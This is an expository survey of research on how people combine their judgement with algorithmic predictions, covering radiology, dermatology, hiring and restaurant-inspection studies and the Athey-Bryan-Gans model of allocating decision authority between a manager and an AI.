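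Lack of effort or unfamiliarity with the AI is an unlikely explanation. The radiologists performed about as well as those who had originally diagnosed the same patients at Stanford, and offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Before starting, they learned how the AI had performed in earlier research and saw 50 examples of its output. Only 16 per cent of those who answered a survey afterwards considered the AI inaccurate.

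### When the AI helped and when it harmed

The AI changed radiologists' average performance little because gains in some cases almost cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a condition a very low probability, and worse when its prediction was in the middle of the range. Grouped by their assessments without the AI, radiologists who were unsure did better with it, and those who were already confident that the condition was absent did worse. Someone who followed Bayes' rule with correct beliefs would not do worse with the AI, on average, whatever it predicted.

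Agarwal and colleagues estimated b and d using the radiologists who had read the same X-rays with and without the AI. The unaided reports gave the odds from the radiologist's own evidence. To find what a radiologist should have concluded from both sources, the economists trained another algorithm to predict the panel's verdict from the AI's predictions and the unaided reports. Comparing this conclusion with the unaided report gave the correct likelihood ratio. The economists also calculated the ratio that a radiologist who ignored the overlap would use, by comparing the AI's prediction with how common the condition is among all patients. Then they tested which ratio better explained what radiologists reported after seeing the AI's prediction.

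The version that ignores the overlap fitted much better. Its estimates are 0.26 for b (standard error 0.02) and 0.88 for d (standard error 0.01), so radiologists made both mistakes. With these weights, the radiologist in the pneumonia example would report 53 per cent, a small move in the wrong direction. In the versions that allow for the overlap, b is 0.25 or 0.53 and d is about 1, so the finding of automation neglect doesn't depend on which version is right.

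The next table sorts cases by how ignoring the overlap would change the radiologist's estimate. The last two columns show how the AI changed the gap between the reported probability and the panel's verdict, so a negative number is an improvement.

| If the radiologist ignores the overlap, the AI's prediction appears to point | Share of cases | Actual change in gap (percentage points) | Change with correct use |
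|---|---|---|---|
| The right way, no more strongly than it should | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| The right way, but too strongly | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| The wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

Correct use would have produced gains in every row. Underweighting alone would have shrunk these gains but could not have turned them into losses, so Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists also neglected the overlap. Radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, which is evidence against another explanation the economists considered, that radiologists were reluctant to rule anything out for fear of being sued. Given the radiologists' mistakes, the economists calculate that most cases should go to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone.

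Grether's formula may not describe how people respond to every kind of advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (a data-generating process, or how the evidence arises), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) collected 60,252 pairs of estimates from 377 people. Participants guessed how likely it was that someone in a photograph was over 21, then could revise their guess after seeing an AI recommendation of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21". Under the formula, evidence that moves someone from 50 to 75 per cent would move someone else from 10 to only 25 per cent. Participants instead changed their estimates most when the recommendation contradicted a confident guess, and hardly at all when it confirmed one.

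The pattern was the same whether or not participants knew how accurate the AI was. A different rule fitted better. Under this rule, people keep a guess that already agrees with the recommendation, and otherwise move part of the way towards the nearest guess that would agree. These participants saw only a recommendation, whereas the radiologists saw a probability, so the radiology estimates may still be right for that setting. But a b of 0.26 should not be taken as a general measure of how people treat algorithms.

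### People who misjudge their own accuracy

Even someone who weighs a prediction correctly can make the wrong decision if they overrate their own evidence. Suppose a person is 90 per cent sure that someone else is over 21 (odds of 9), but is right only 60 per cent of the time when they feel this sure (odds of 1.5). An AI then predicts that the other person is not over 21, with a likelihood ratio of 1/4. Bayes' rule lowers the odds from 9 to 2.25, or 69 per cent, so they keep their answer. Had they started from the correct odds of 1.5, the same prediction would have lowered them to 0.375, or 27 per cent, and they would have changed their answer.

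Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, tested whether such people gain less from an AI. They asked 732 people to judge 160 photographs of this kind, and randomly chose 493 of them to see an AI's probability for half of the photographs. They measured two traits on the photographs that everyone judged alone:

- Ability is the share of photographs a person classified correctly.
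- Calibration is how close their average confidence came to that share. Someone who is 75 per cent confident on average and right 75 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated.

Four-fifths of participants were overconfident. On average, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 10.6 percentage points.

Seeing the AI's predictions raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5 per cent, but 68 per cent of those who saw them would have done better by copying them. People with low ability gained more because they had more room to improve. Among people of equal ability, a calibration score one standard deviation higher was associated with an extra gain of about 1.4 points. People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points. Overconfident people lost out mainly when the AI was right, and underconfident people when it was wrong.

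The AI also narrowed the gap in accuracy between people at the 75th and 25th percentiles by 34 per cent. Caplin and colleagues estimate that the gap would have narrowed by 61 per cent if everyone had been perfectly calibrated, because the weakest performers were often the most overconfident. This estimate assumes that better calibration would cause larger gains. The experiment randomised access to the AI but not calibration, so well-calibrated people may have gained more for some other reason.

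Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for the same pattern in the data on all 227 radiologists. Across 15 conditions, the radiologists agreed with the panel 90.1 per cent of the time without the AI and 90.6 per cent with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained a further 0.49 percentage points (standard error 0.22). That is about as large as the average gain, but the evidence is not strong. The result falls just short of significance when every radiologist is weighted equally. It is also weaker under a stricter measure of calibration, taken separately at each level of confidence. The stricter measure matters because someone who is overconfident about hard cases and underconfident about easy ones can look well calibrated on average.

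### Judging an algorithm by its mistakes

People also have to know how reliable an algorithm is to weigh its predictions correctly. The radiologists received performance figures, but many people have to judge reliability from the few answers they happen to see. Early experiments on algorithm aversion showed that seeing an algorithm make mistakes discourages people from using it, and later ones show that some mistakes discourage them more than others.

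Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge an AI's mistakes as they would a person's. Suppose good maths students fail an easy question 5 per cent of the time and weak students fail it 30 per cent of the time, while for a hard question the rates are 60 and 80 per cent. Failing the easy question multiplies the odds that a student is weak by six, but failing the hard one multiplies them by only 1.33. Judging ability this way works for people because they find the same questions hard, but not for an AI that tends to get different questions wrong.

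Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school maths problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, a language model now long out of date. The model got 82 per cent right and people got 67 per cent, but the questions that people found hard were no harder for the model. Participants who had to predict the model's answers still expected it to do worse on those questions. They lost more confidence in it when they saw it fail an easy question than when they saw it fail a hard one.

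This way of thinking can make people trust an AI too much as well as too little. In another experiment, participants chose 60 times between a person and the AI, and saw each time whether the one they chose had got the answer right. The AI solved 66 per cent of problems, whether easy or hard, while people solved 78 per cent of the easy ones and 23 per cent of the hard ones. It was therefore best to use the AI only for hard problems. But someone who sees the AI do well on hard problems may conclude that it is even better at easy ones.

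When the AI had a name and a chatbot's typing effect, 34 per cent of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15 per cent when the experimenters described it as a black box. The share who chose the best policy was 55 per cent with the chatbot version and 73 per cent with the black-box version.

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed parents real answers that were equally useless, but some were less related to the question than others. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or, less understandably, advice on baby food. Among parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39 per cent chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49 per cent of those who saw the more understandable ones. Few went on to use Dewey, about 6 people in the first group and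 15 in the second. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so a strange mistake was a poor reason to give up on it.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied how people generalise from a single answer. They collected 18,972 examples in which someone estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. A model trained on these responses predicted a change 46 per cent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one.

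Vafa and colleagues then compared the predicted expectations with the performance of eight language models. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched expectations best when a user needed to be only 50 per cent sure of an answer before relying on a model, but worst, by a small margin, when the user needed to be 99 per cent sure. Its successes led people to expect correct answers to questions that it got wrong. Today's models make fewer mistakes, so the ranking is only of historical interest, but a model that usually succeeds can still lead people to trust it on the questions it fails.

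### Do professionals now rely too much on language models?

Early trials with language models repeated the radiologists' disappointing result. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but they didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

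These comparisons suggest that doctors used good advice too little, but they don't show how the same doctors would respond to bad advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured responses to both good and bad advice. They asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with links to its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Their figures for the 736 decisions imply the following breakdown.

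| Number of decisions | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Doctor wrong at first | 171 | 44 |

When the model was right and the doctor was wrong, doctors switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 cases (64.3 per cent). When the model was wrong and the doctor was right, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6 per cent). Doctors were therefore about as likely to reject good advice as to follow bad advice. But because the model was usually right, rejecting good advice left 61 mistakes uncorrected, while following bad advice introduced only 17.

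Doctors using the model did no better than the model alone, which was correct 87.5 per cent of the time. If they had always chosen correctly between their own first answer and the model's, they would have been correct 94 per cent of the time.

The doctors used the sources to decide when to trust the model. They accepted 76.9 per cent of its helpful corrections when they thought at least one source supported its answer, but only 34 per cent otherwise. This was sensible, since answers with supporting sources were right more often. But when the model was wrong and the doctors were initially right, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases where a source seemed to support the model, compared with 23 of 25 where none did. These numbers are small, and the study didn't randomise which answers had convincing sources. A doctor who already found an answer persuasive may also have been more willing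 to see support for it.

Other experiments, with AI tools that were not language models, show how strongly reliance depends on the circumstances. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 per cent when the suggestion was right to 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Anyone who trusts a generally reliable source will do worse when it is wrong, and these readers had reason to trust the suggestions because the first ten were correct.

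In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on the analysis of tissue samples, medical professionals gave their own assessments more weight than the AI's. Time pressure increased the AI's influence, and people with more experience relied on it less. Experience may therefore protect people from bad advice but also lead them to ignore good advice.

The same professionals sometimes rely too much on predictions and sometimes too little, so over-reliance has not simply replaced under-reliance. Most of the trials used written cases or past images, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out for language models, so they provide little evidence about busy clinics. If models improved but doctors kept the habits that Chanda and colleagues observed, rejecting good advice would cause a growing share of doctors' avoidable mistakes. But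 those habits may change, since people who rarely see a model make a mistake have less reason to check it.

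## Who should have the final say, and should the algorithm be as good as possible?

If people check an algorithm less as it improves, a better algorithm won't always lead to better decisions. An organisation could respond by changing who has the final say, or even by using a worse algorithm. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model both choices in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They show that an employer may do better by letting a person overrule an AI, even when the employer would prefer the AI's choice, because people work harder when they have the final say.

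### Bosses who know too much

The model adapts the theory of bosses and subordinates in Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In that theory, a boss who knows little about the options keeps the right to decide but usually approves whatever a subordinate proposes, for fear of picking something worse. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb took the idea of a machine's real authority from the same paper.

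In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a boss and a subordinate can each work to learn about the options. If the boss learns enough, the boss picks their own favourite and the subordinate's work is wasted. A well-informed boss therefore discourages the subordinate from learning about the options. Giving the subordinate the right to decide restores their motivation, but the boss loses control over the choice.

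A boss who is too busy to interfere has a similar effect, because subordinates know that their proposals will probably go through and so put more work into them. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run organisations always have somewhat overloaded bosses.

In Athey and colleagues' model, an AI replaces the boss's research and investigates every decision at no extra cost. The AI doesn't get overloaded as a boss can, so an employer that wants to leave room for people's initiative has to do so deliberately.

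### The model

Suppose an employer needs to fill a job, and both a hiring manager and an AI can assess the candidates. The employer and the manager prefer different candidates.

| Choice | Value to the employer | Value to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's favourite | B | βb |
| The manager's favourite | αB | b |
| An unsuitable candidate | A large loss | A large loss |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |

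The congruence parameters, α and β, measure how closely the preferences of the employer and the manager align. Both are above 0 and at most 1. If α is 0.8, the employer gets 80 per cent as much from the manager's favourite candidate as from their own favourite. If β is 0.5, the manager gets half as much from the employer's favourite as from their own. Before anyone investigates, the candidates all look the same, and hiring one at random is worse than leaving the job empty.

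The manager chooses how much effort, e, to put in. With probability e they learn what every candidate is worth, and otherwise they learn nothing. Effort lowers the manager's payoff by g(e), which rises faster and faster as e increases. With probability E, which everyone knows in advance, the AI works out what every candidate is worth and recommends the employer's favourite. Otherwise it recommends nobody.

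The employer first gives decision authority to the manager or the AI. The manager then chooses how hard to work. Whichever of the two lacks authority reports what it has found, and the other makes the choice. If the AI has authority, the payoffs are

employer: EB + (1 − E)eαB

manager: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

If the manager has authority, they are

employer: eαB + (1 − e)EB

manager: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)

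Authority affects the choice only when both the manager and the AI have succeeded, because otherwise there is at most one recommendation to follow. If the manager's effort were fixed, the employer would always gain Ee(1 − α)B by giving authority to the AI instead of the manager. The case for human authority therefore depends only on how it affects the manager's effort.

### Why better AI reduces effort

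The manager keeps working until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in. Under AI authority, effort pays off only when the AI fails, so the manager chooses e to satisfy

g′(e) = (1 − E)b

where g′(e) is the cost of a little more effort. Under human authority, the manager's findings always count. But if the AI has also succeeded, the manager would have received βb without doing anything, so effort adds only the difference:

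g′(e) = (1 − βE)b

Both right-hand sides shrink as E rises, so a better AI reduces the manager's effort whoever has authority. The second is never smaller than the first, because β is at most 1, so the manager never works harder under AI authority than under human authority.

For example, if B = b = 1, α = 0.8, β = 0.5 and the cost of effort is e²/2, the manager's effort is 1 − E under AI authority and 1 − 0.5E under human authority.

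| AI's success rate (E) | Effort, AI authority | Effort, human authority | Employer's payoff, AI authority | Employer's payoff, human authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.00 | – | 0.80 |
| 0.375 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

Introducing an AI that succeeds 37.5 per cent of the time makes the employer worse off, whoever decides. The manager always finds a good candidate without the AI but works less with it, and sometimes both fail and the job stays empty. The employer gains only if the AI succeeds more than 75 per cent of the time.

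This result depends on how well the manager would do alone. Suppose effort costs twice as much, so that a manager with no AI succeeds only half the time and the employer gets 0.40. Adding the AI that succeeds 37.5 per cent of the time now raises the employer's payoff to 0.53 under AI authority and 0.55 under human authority, and any further improvement in the AI raises it more. The manager still works less as the AI improves, but the employer loses less from this because the manager would have succeeded less often alone.

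Athey and colleagues give two conditions, either of which ensures that the employer always prefers a better AI. One is that α is low enough, so that the manager's effort is worth little to the employer. The other is that effort doesn't respond too strongly to the AI's success rate:

g′(e) / [g″(e)(1 − e)] ≤ 1

where g″(e) is how quickly the cost of extra effort rises. In both versions of the example, this means that the manager must succeed no more than half the time.

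### When should the manager decide?

If the employer is going to use an AI anyway, it still has to choose who decides. Comparing the two formulas for the employer's payoff shows that, when E is below α, AI authority is better if

effort under human authority / effort under AI authority ≤ α(1 − E) / (α − E)

The left-hand side is how many times harder the manager works when they have the final say. The right-hand side is how many times harder they would have to work to make up for choosing their own favourite. If E is 0.5 in the original example, the manager works 1.5 times as hard with the final say, which is more than the 1.33 times the employer needs, so the manager should decide. If the success rate is above two-thirds, the AI should decide. If E is at least α, the AI should always decide, because even a manager who never failed would do no better for the employer than the AI alone.

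The answer also depends on how strongly effort responds to incentives. Suppose the cost of effort is e^(1+γ)/(1 + γ), where a higher γ means a weaker response. The ratio on the left is then

[(1 − βE) / (1 − E)]^(1/γ)

With E still at 0.5, raising γ from 1 to 2 lowers this ratio from 1.5 to 1.22. That is below 1.33, so the AI should now decide. The employer gains little by giving people the final say if they would work about equally hard without it.

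The working paper mistakenly raises (1 − E)/(1 − βE) to the power γ, when the exponent should be −1/γ. The incorrect ratio is never above 1, so it implies that the AI should always decide. When γ is 1, the condition simplifies to 1 ≥ αβ, which is true for every possible α and β. The paper concludes that the AI should decide as long as γ is not too high, but the correct condition is that γ is not too low.

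The paper's formula for the employer's gain from AI authority, (1 − α)(1 − 2E)B, is also wrong. With the cost of effort at e²/2 and b at 1, the gain is

E[1 − 2α + αβ + (α − β)E]B

The correct formula supports Athey and colleagues' statement that a weaker AI strengthens the case for human authority, whereas the incorrect one would favour AI authority when the AI is weak.

Authority also affects whether the manager wants the AI to improve. A manager with the final say benefits from a better AI, because it is a better fallback when their own search fails. If the AI has the final say, a better AI also overrules the manager more often. In the original example, a manager working under an AI that succeeds 37.5 per cent of the time would be worse off after any small improvement, and so would have a reason to withhold knowledge that could help its developers. Aghion and Tirole found that human subordinates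 may likewise keep information from a boss who might use it to overrule them.

### Four kinds of AI

Athey and colleagues classify AI by who should have authority and whether the employer should want the AI to be as good as possible.

| | Better AI helps the employer | Worse or biased AI helps the employer |
|---|---|---|
| **AI has authority** | Replacement AI | Unreliable AI |
| **Person has authority** | Augmentation AI | Antagonistic AI |

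Replacement AI is good enough that the person's effort hardly matters. In the original example, an AI that succeeds 90 per cent of the time should decide, and the employer should keep improving it until the manager is unnecessary.

With augmentation AI, the person decides and a better AI makes the pair more successful. In the version of the example where effort costs twice as much, the AI is of this kind as long as it succeeds less than two-thirds of the time.

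An "unreliable AI" has the final say, but the employer deliberately makes it succeed less often than it could. Suppose the manager cares twice as much about the choice as in the original example, so b is 2. When the AI has the final say, the manager works as hard as possible as long as the AI succeeds no more than 50 per cent of the time. An AI that succeeds half the time gives the employer a payoff of 0.90, while one that succeeds 75 per cent of the time gives only 0.85, because the manager works half as hard. The employer should use the less reliable AI unless one that succeeds more than 87.5 per cent of the time is available. In the original example, by contrast, the employer should always use either the best AI available or none.

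An antagonistic AI makes choices that the person dislikes. When the person has the final say, they work harder to avoid relying on its suggestions. In the version where effort costs twice as much, suppose the best available AI succeeds 20 per cent of the time. If it recommends the employer's favourite, the employer gets 0.47. If it recommends someone worth 0.8 to the employer and nothing to the manager, the manager's effort rises from 0.45 to 0.50 and the employer gets 0.48. The gain is small because the employer also gets a worse candidate whenever the manager falls back on the AI. When the AI has the final say, this kind of bias never helps, because the manager can't avoid the AI's choice by working harder.

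In an interview with Miller (2020), Athey gives the example of hiring managers who prefer people who look like them. An AI trained on their past decisions would reproduce this preference, and the managers would be content to let it choose. An unbiased AI might motivate them to read every application so they could argue for their own favourites, but they would be using the extra effort to further the bias that the employer wanted to remove. Letting the AI overrule the managers would prevent this, but it would leave them unmotivated.

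### How much depends on the assumptions?

The case for a worse AI is weaker if the employer can motivate people in other ways. Aghion and Tirole assume for most of their analysis that subordinates don't respond to money, either because they can't bear any risk to their income or because no contract can specify what the boss wants. Athey and colleagues also leave out pay. An employer that could reward managers for finding good candidates might be able to use the best AI and still get them to put in effort. Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim (2024), in *Strategic automation and decision-making authority*, find that automation can substitute for incentive contracts. Fear of blame may also motivate people, as it seems to for some judges.

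The manager also has to know how good the AI is. Suppose the AI in the original example has authority and succeeds 75 per cent of the time, but the manager thinks it succeeds only 37.5 per cent of the time. The manager then puts in effort of 0.63 instead of 0.25, and the employer gets 0.88 instead of 0.80. The employer would therefore rather have a good AI that the manager underestimates than a bad AI. The manager's mistake may not last, since the manager would eventually notice how often the AI succeeds.

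The order of events matters even more. In the model, the manager must work before learning whether the AI has succeeded. If the AI went first and the manager investigated only when it failed, the manager's effort would always count. In the original example, the manager would then work as hard as possible in those cases, and an AI that succeeded 75 per cent of the time would give the employer 0.95. With this order, a better AI would always help. The trade-off is therefore most relevant to work such as supervising a self-driving lorry, where the driver can't wait for the AI to fail before starting to pay attention.

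This alternative works only because the AI in the model recommends nobody when it fails. Many real algorithms give an answer in every case, and some answers are wrong, so the person can't tell when their effort is needed.

The model also assumes that reports are verifiable, meaning that the manager can prove what they have found. This assumption matters less than it might seem, because the manager's favourite always has some value to the employer, who would therefore accept even an unproven recommendation when the AI has failed. A more serious limitation is the assumption that the manager learns either everything or nothing. A bail judge might know one useful fact about a defendant and still need the algorithm's prediction for the rest. The model can't represent such a judge, because in it the person and the AI each help only when the other has failed completely.

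Finally, the basic model assumes that a successful AI does exactly what the employer wants. More recent theory relaxes this assumption. For example, Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies delegation to an AI whose alignment is unknown.

### Do recruiters try less when the AI is better?

Dell'Acqua tested the link between AI quality and effort by hiring 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. The recruiters had to identify applicants whose mathematical ability was above a certain level. The applications described real people who had taken a maths test in an international survey of adult skills, so their scores were known, which avoids the selective labels problem.

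The experiment randomly divided the recruiters into four groups. One group had no AI. The others received AI recommendations that were right about 75 per cent, 85 per cent or more than 99 per cent of the time, depending on the group, and the instructions stated the accuracy. The first 12 applications were for practice, and recruiters learned after each one whether they had been right. The main results cover the other 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

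| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Over 99% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' accuracy | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85 per cent accurate AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75 per cent accurate AI, a highly significant difference that fits the prediction that people try less when the AI is better. The model also predicts that people with no AI work hardest, but recruiters with no AI spent about as long as those with the better AI, and the weaker AI made people spend longer. Some of the extra time may have gone into comparing their own views with the AI's. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to see more of an application, did not differ significantly between the groups.

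The evidence that the weaker AI led to better decisions is thin. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also used a ten-point measure on which recruiters score higher for being confident when they are right and lower when they are wrong. On this measure, the advantage of the weaker AI is borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls) and came mainly from more experienced recruiters.

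The figures for how often recruiters followed the AI are also puzzling. They reportedly followed the 75 per cent accurate AI only 53 per cent of the time. If they had ignored it and made mistakes independently of it, they would still have agreed with it about 61 per cent of the time.

Even if the weaker AI did help recruiters, the employer could have done better by letting an AI decide alone. Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that decisions would have been right much more often if nobody had overruled the 85 per cent accurate AI. Recruiters with the weaker AI did no better than if they had simply followed it. Those with the almost perfect AI still rejected about 15 per cent of its recommendations, so their accuracy was about 15 points lower than the AI's. Overruling good advice reduced recruiters' accuracy more than paying too little attention did. In the terms of Athey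 and colleagues, this task called for replacement AI.

Collins also doubts that the result would replicate. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and the weaker one "well", so recruiters may have responded to the wording rather than the difference in accuracy. The HBS AI Institute, however, calls the results "clear and striking" in *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*.

Dell'Acqua's own theory explains how a better AI could lead to worse decisions. Suppose a right answer is worth $10 to a recruiter, and checking an application takes $1 worth of effort and always reveals the right answer. The recruiter will check whenever the AI is less than 90 per cent likely to be right. If a better AI is 92 per cent likely to be right, the recruiter stops checking and gets 8 per cent of those cases wrong. Under this theory, people who underrate the AI make better decisions, because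 they keep checking. The experiment doesn't fit the assumption that effort leads to the right answer, since recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The difference in time appeared even though the recruiters, who were paid about $40 an hour on average, could also earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might reduce the difference.

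### Inspectors who kept the final say

People may also use their authority badly because they wrongly believe they know better. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) studies restaurant inspectors who received recommendations from two algorithms and often overrode them. The city was Boston, according to an earlier draft, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019).

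*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022), a later draft, gives the fullest account of the design. In February and March 2016, each inspector listed the restaurants they intended to visit. The city then added restaurants that the two algorithms had ranked highly and shuffled the combined list. One algorithm averaged the number of violations at each restaurant's past inspections. The other used a more complex method and added data from the review site Yelp. The city asked inspectors to work down the list, but they could still choose where to go. They knew the extra restaurants came from an analysis of data, but the city did not mention an algorithm.

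Inspectors scored violations by seriousness, with one point for a minor problem and five for one likely to cause illness. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked in their top 20 averaged 6.8 points. Those chosen by either algorithm averaged about 5 points more. The simple algorithm did about as well as the complex one, although the study was too small to rule out a substantial difference.

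Inspectors visited 58 per cent of the restaurants that only they had ranked in the top 20, but fewer than 30 per cent of those that only one of the algorithms had ranked there. If they had made the same number of visits in total but visited the same share of each group, they would have found about 10 per cent more violations per visit. If they had visited the algorithms' choices first, they would have found about 40 per cent more.

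These calculations assume that the restaurants inspectors skipped were like the ones they visited. If inspectors could tell which of the algorithms' choices were worst and went only to those, the potential gain would be smaller. Glaeser and colleagues found no sign that inspectors had favoured the restaurants the algorithms ranked highest, but inspectors might still have picked out the worst ones by noticing something the algorithms missed.

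Inspectors most often explained their overrides by saying that the recommendations ignored travel distance. Yet an algorithm had often recommended a restaurant closer than the one they visited next. Inspectors also did not clearly do better on other goals, such as visiting restaurants overdue for inspection or finding more serious violations. They tended to choose older restaurants, and people involved in the project said that inspectors associated age with violations. According to the published abstract, inspectors overrode the algorithms partly to pursue other goals, but this did not improve the results.

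Athey and colleagues' model leaves out this kind of mistake. In the model, a manager who thinks they know the best candidate is always right about what each one is worth, and overrules the AI only because they want something different. But an inspector can want exactly what the city wants and still choose the wrong restaurant. Giving such an inspector authority might make them work harder, but this would help only if the extra work corrected their beliefs. So when people misjudge what they know, the case for giving the algorithm authority is stronger than the model implies.

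Cities rarely take that step. Kim and colleagues interviewed 55 inspection departments, and all of them gave inspectors considerable authority. Managers quoted in the 2022 draft said that inspectors knew things an algorithm might miss. One gave the example of restaurants near a baseball stadium, which may need more inspections as the season approaches because they get busier. In one department that offered algorithmic recommendations, 39 per cent of the 36 inspectors had never used them.

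Neither experiment randomised who had the final say. Dell'Acqua's recruiters and the restaurant inspectors could always overrule the algorithm, so the studies can't show how hard either group would have worked without that right. Cowgill's hiring experiment gave an algorithm the authority to grant interviews, but the recruiters didn't know this, so they had no reason to change how hard they worked.

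## How should a decision aid be designed so that the pair does better?

An organisation that lets people overrule an algorithm can still choose which cases to give them and how much of the algorithm's output to show. These choices matter because simply showing people a prediction seldom produces a joint gain.

### How often do pairs do better?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different measures of performance, the review expresses every difference in standard deviations.

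On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Results varied widely around the average.

| Results included | Pair compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |
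| AI better than the person | −0.54 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |

Bail, hiring and diagnosis are choices between fixed options, and pairs did worse on that type of task. The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and is not significantly different from zero, although it is significantly different from the effect on decisions.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks. People working alone identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. People were right 55 per cent of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73 per cent and the pair only 69 per cent. Automation neglect may explain part of this pattern, since people who stick too closely to their own answers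 lose little if those answers are better than the AI's.

Most of the systems in the 2024 review predate the spread of language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. Across 1,955 results, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone. In these, the pair did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, or 0.20 worse without the outliers. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models were probably well behind those now in use.

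A person with an algorithm sometimes does better than either alone. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a 2021 review by Hemmer and colleagues, which found 53 articles that reported results for the person alone, the algorithm alone, and the two together. The two together did best in 16 of those articles.

Pairs might do better if people could learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. The typical participant made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which were right. Only ten papers included any such feedback. With feedback, pairs did 0.12 standard deviations better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Without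 it, they did 0.17 worse, though both estimates are uncertain.

The difference was larger when participants also saw explanations of the AI's output. Pairs then did 0.30 better with feedback and 0.31 worse without it. None of the studies randomised feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain this result. In bail, full feedback would be impossible anyway because of selective labels.

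### Designing recommendations around people's responses

Developers often train an algorithm to recommend whatever would be best if people always followed it. McLaughlin and Spiess instead start from how people will respond. They adapt the potential-outcomes method, in which researchers consider what would happen under each possible action, although they only ever observe one. McLaughlin and Spiess apply the same idea to decisions. For each applicant, they ask what a manager would do after a recommendation to hire, after a recommendation not to hire, and after no recommendation. There are four kinds of response:

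| Response | Recommendation not to hire | No recommendation | Recommendation to hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Own decision | Own decision | Own decision |
| Comply | Reject | Own decision | Hire |
| Defy | Hire | Own decision | Reject |
| Change | Opposite of own decision | Own decision | Opposite of own decision |

McLaughlin and Spiess assume that people only ever ignore or comply, which is reasonable unless the recommendations are perverse. Let A be the person's own decision and R the recommendation. Let C be 1 if the person complies, and 0 if they ignore the recommendation or don't receive one. If Y is the value of the outcome, the average result is

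E[Y(A)] + E[C × (Y(R) − Y(A))]

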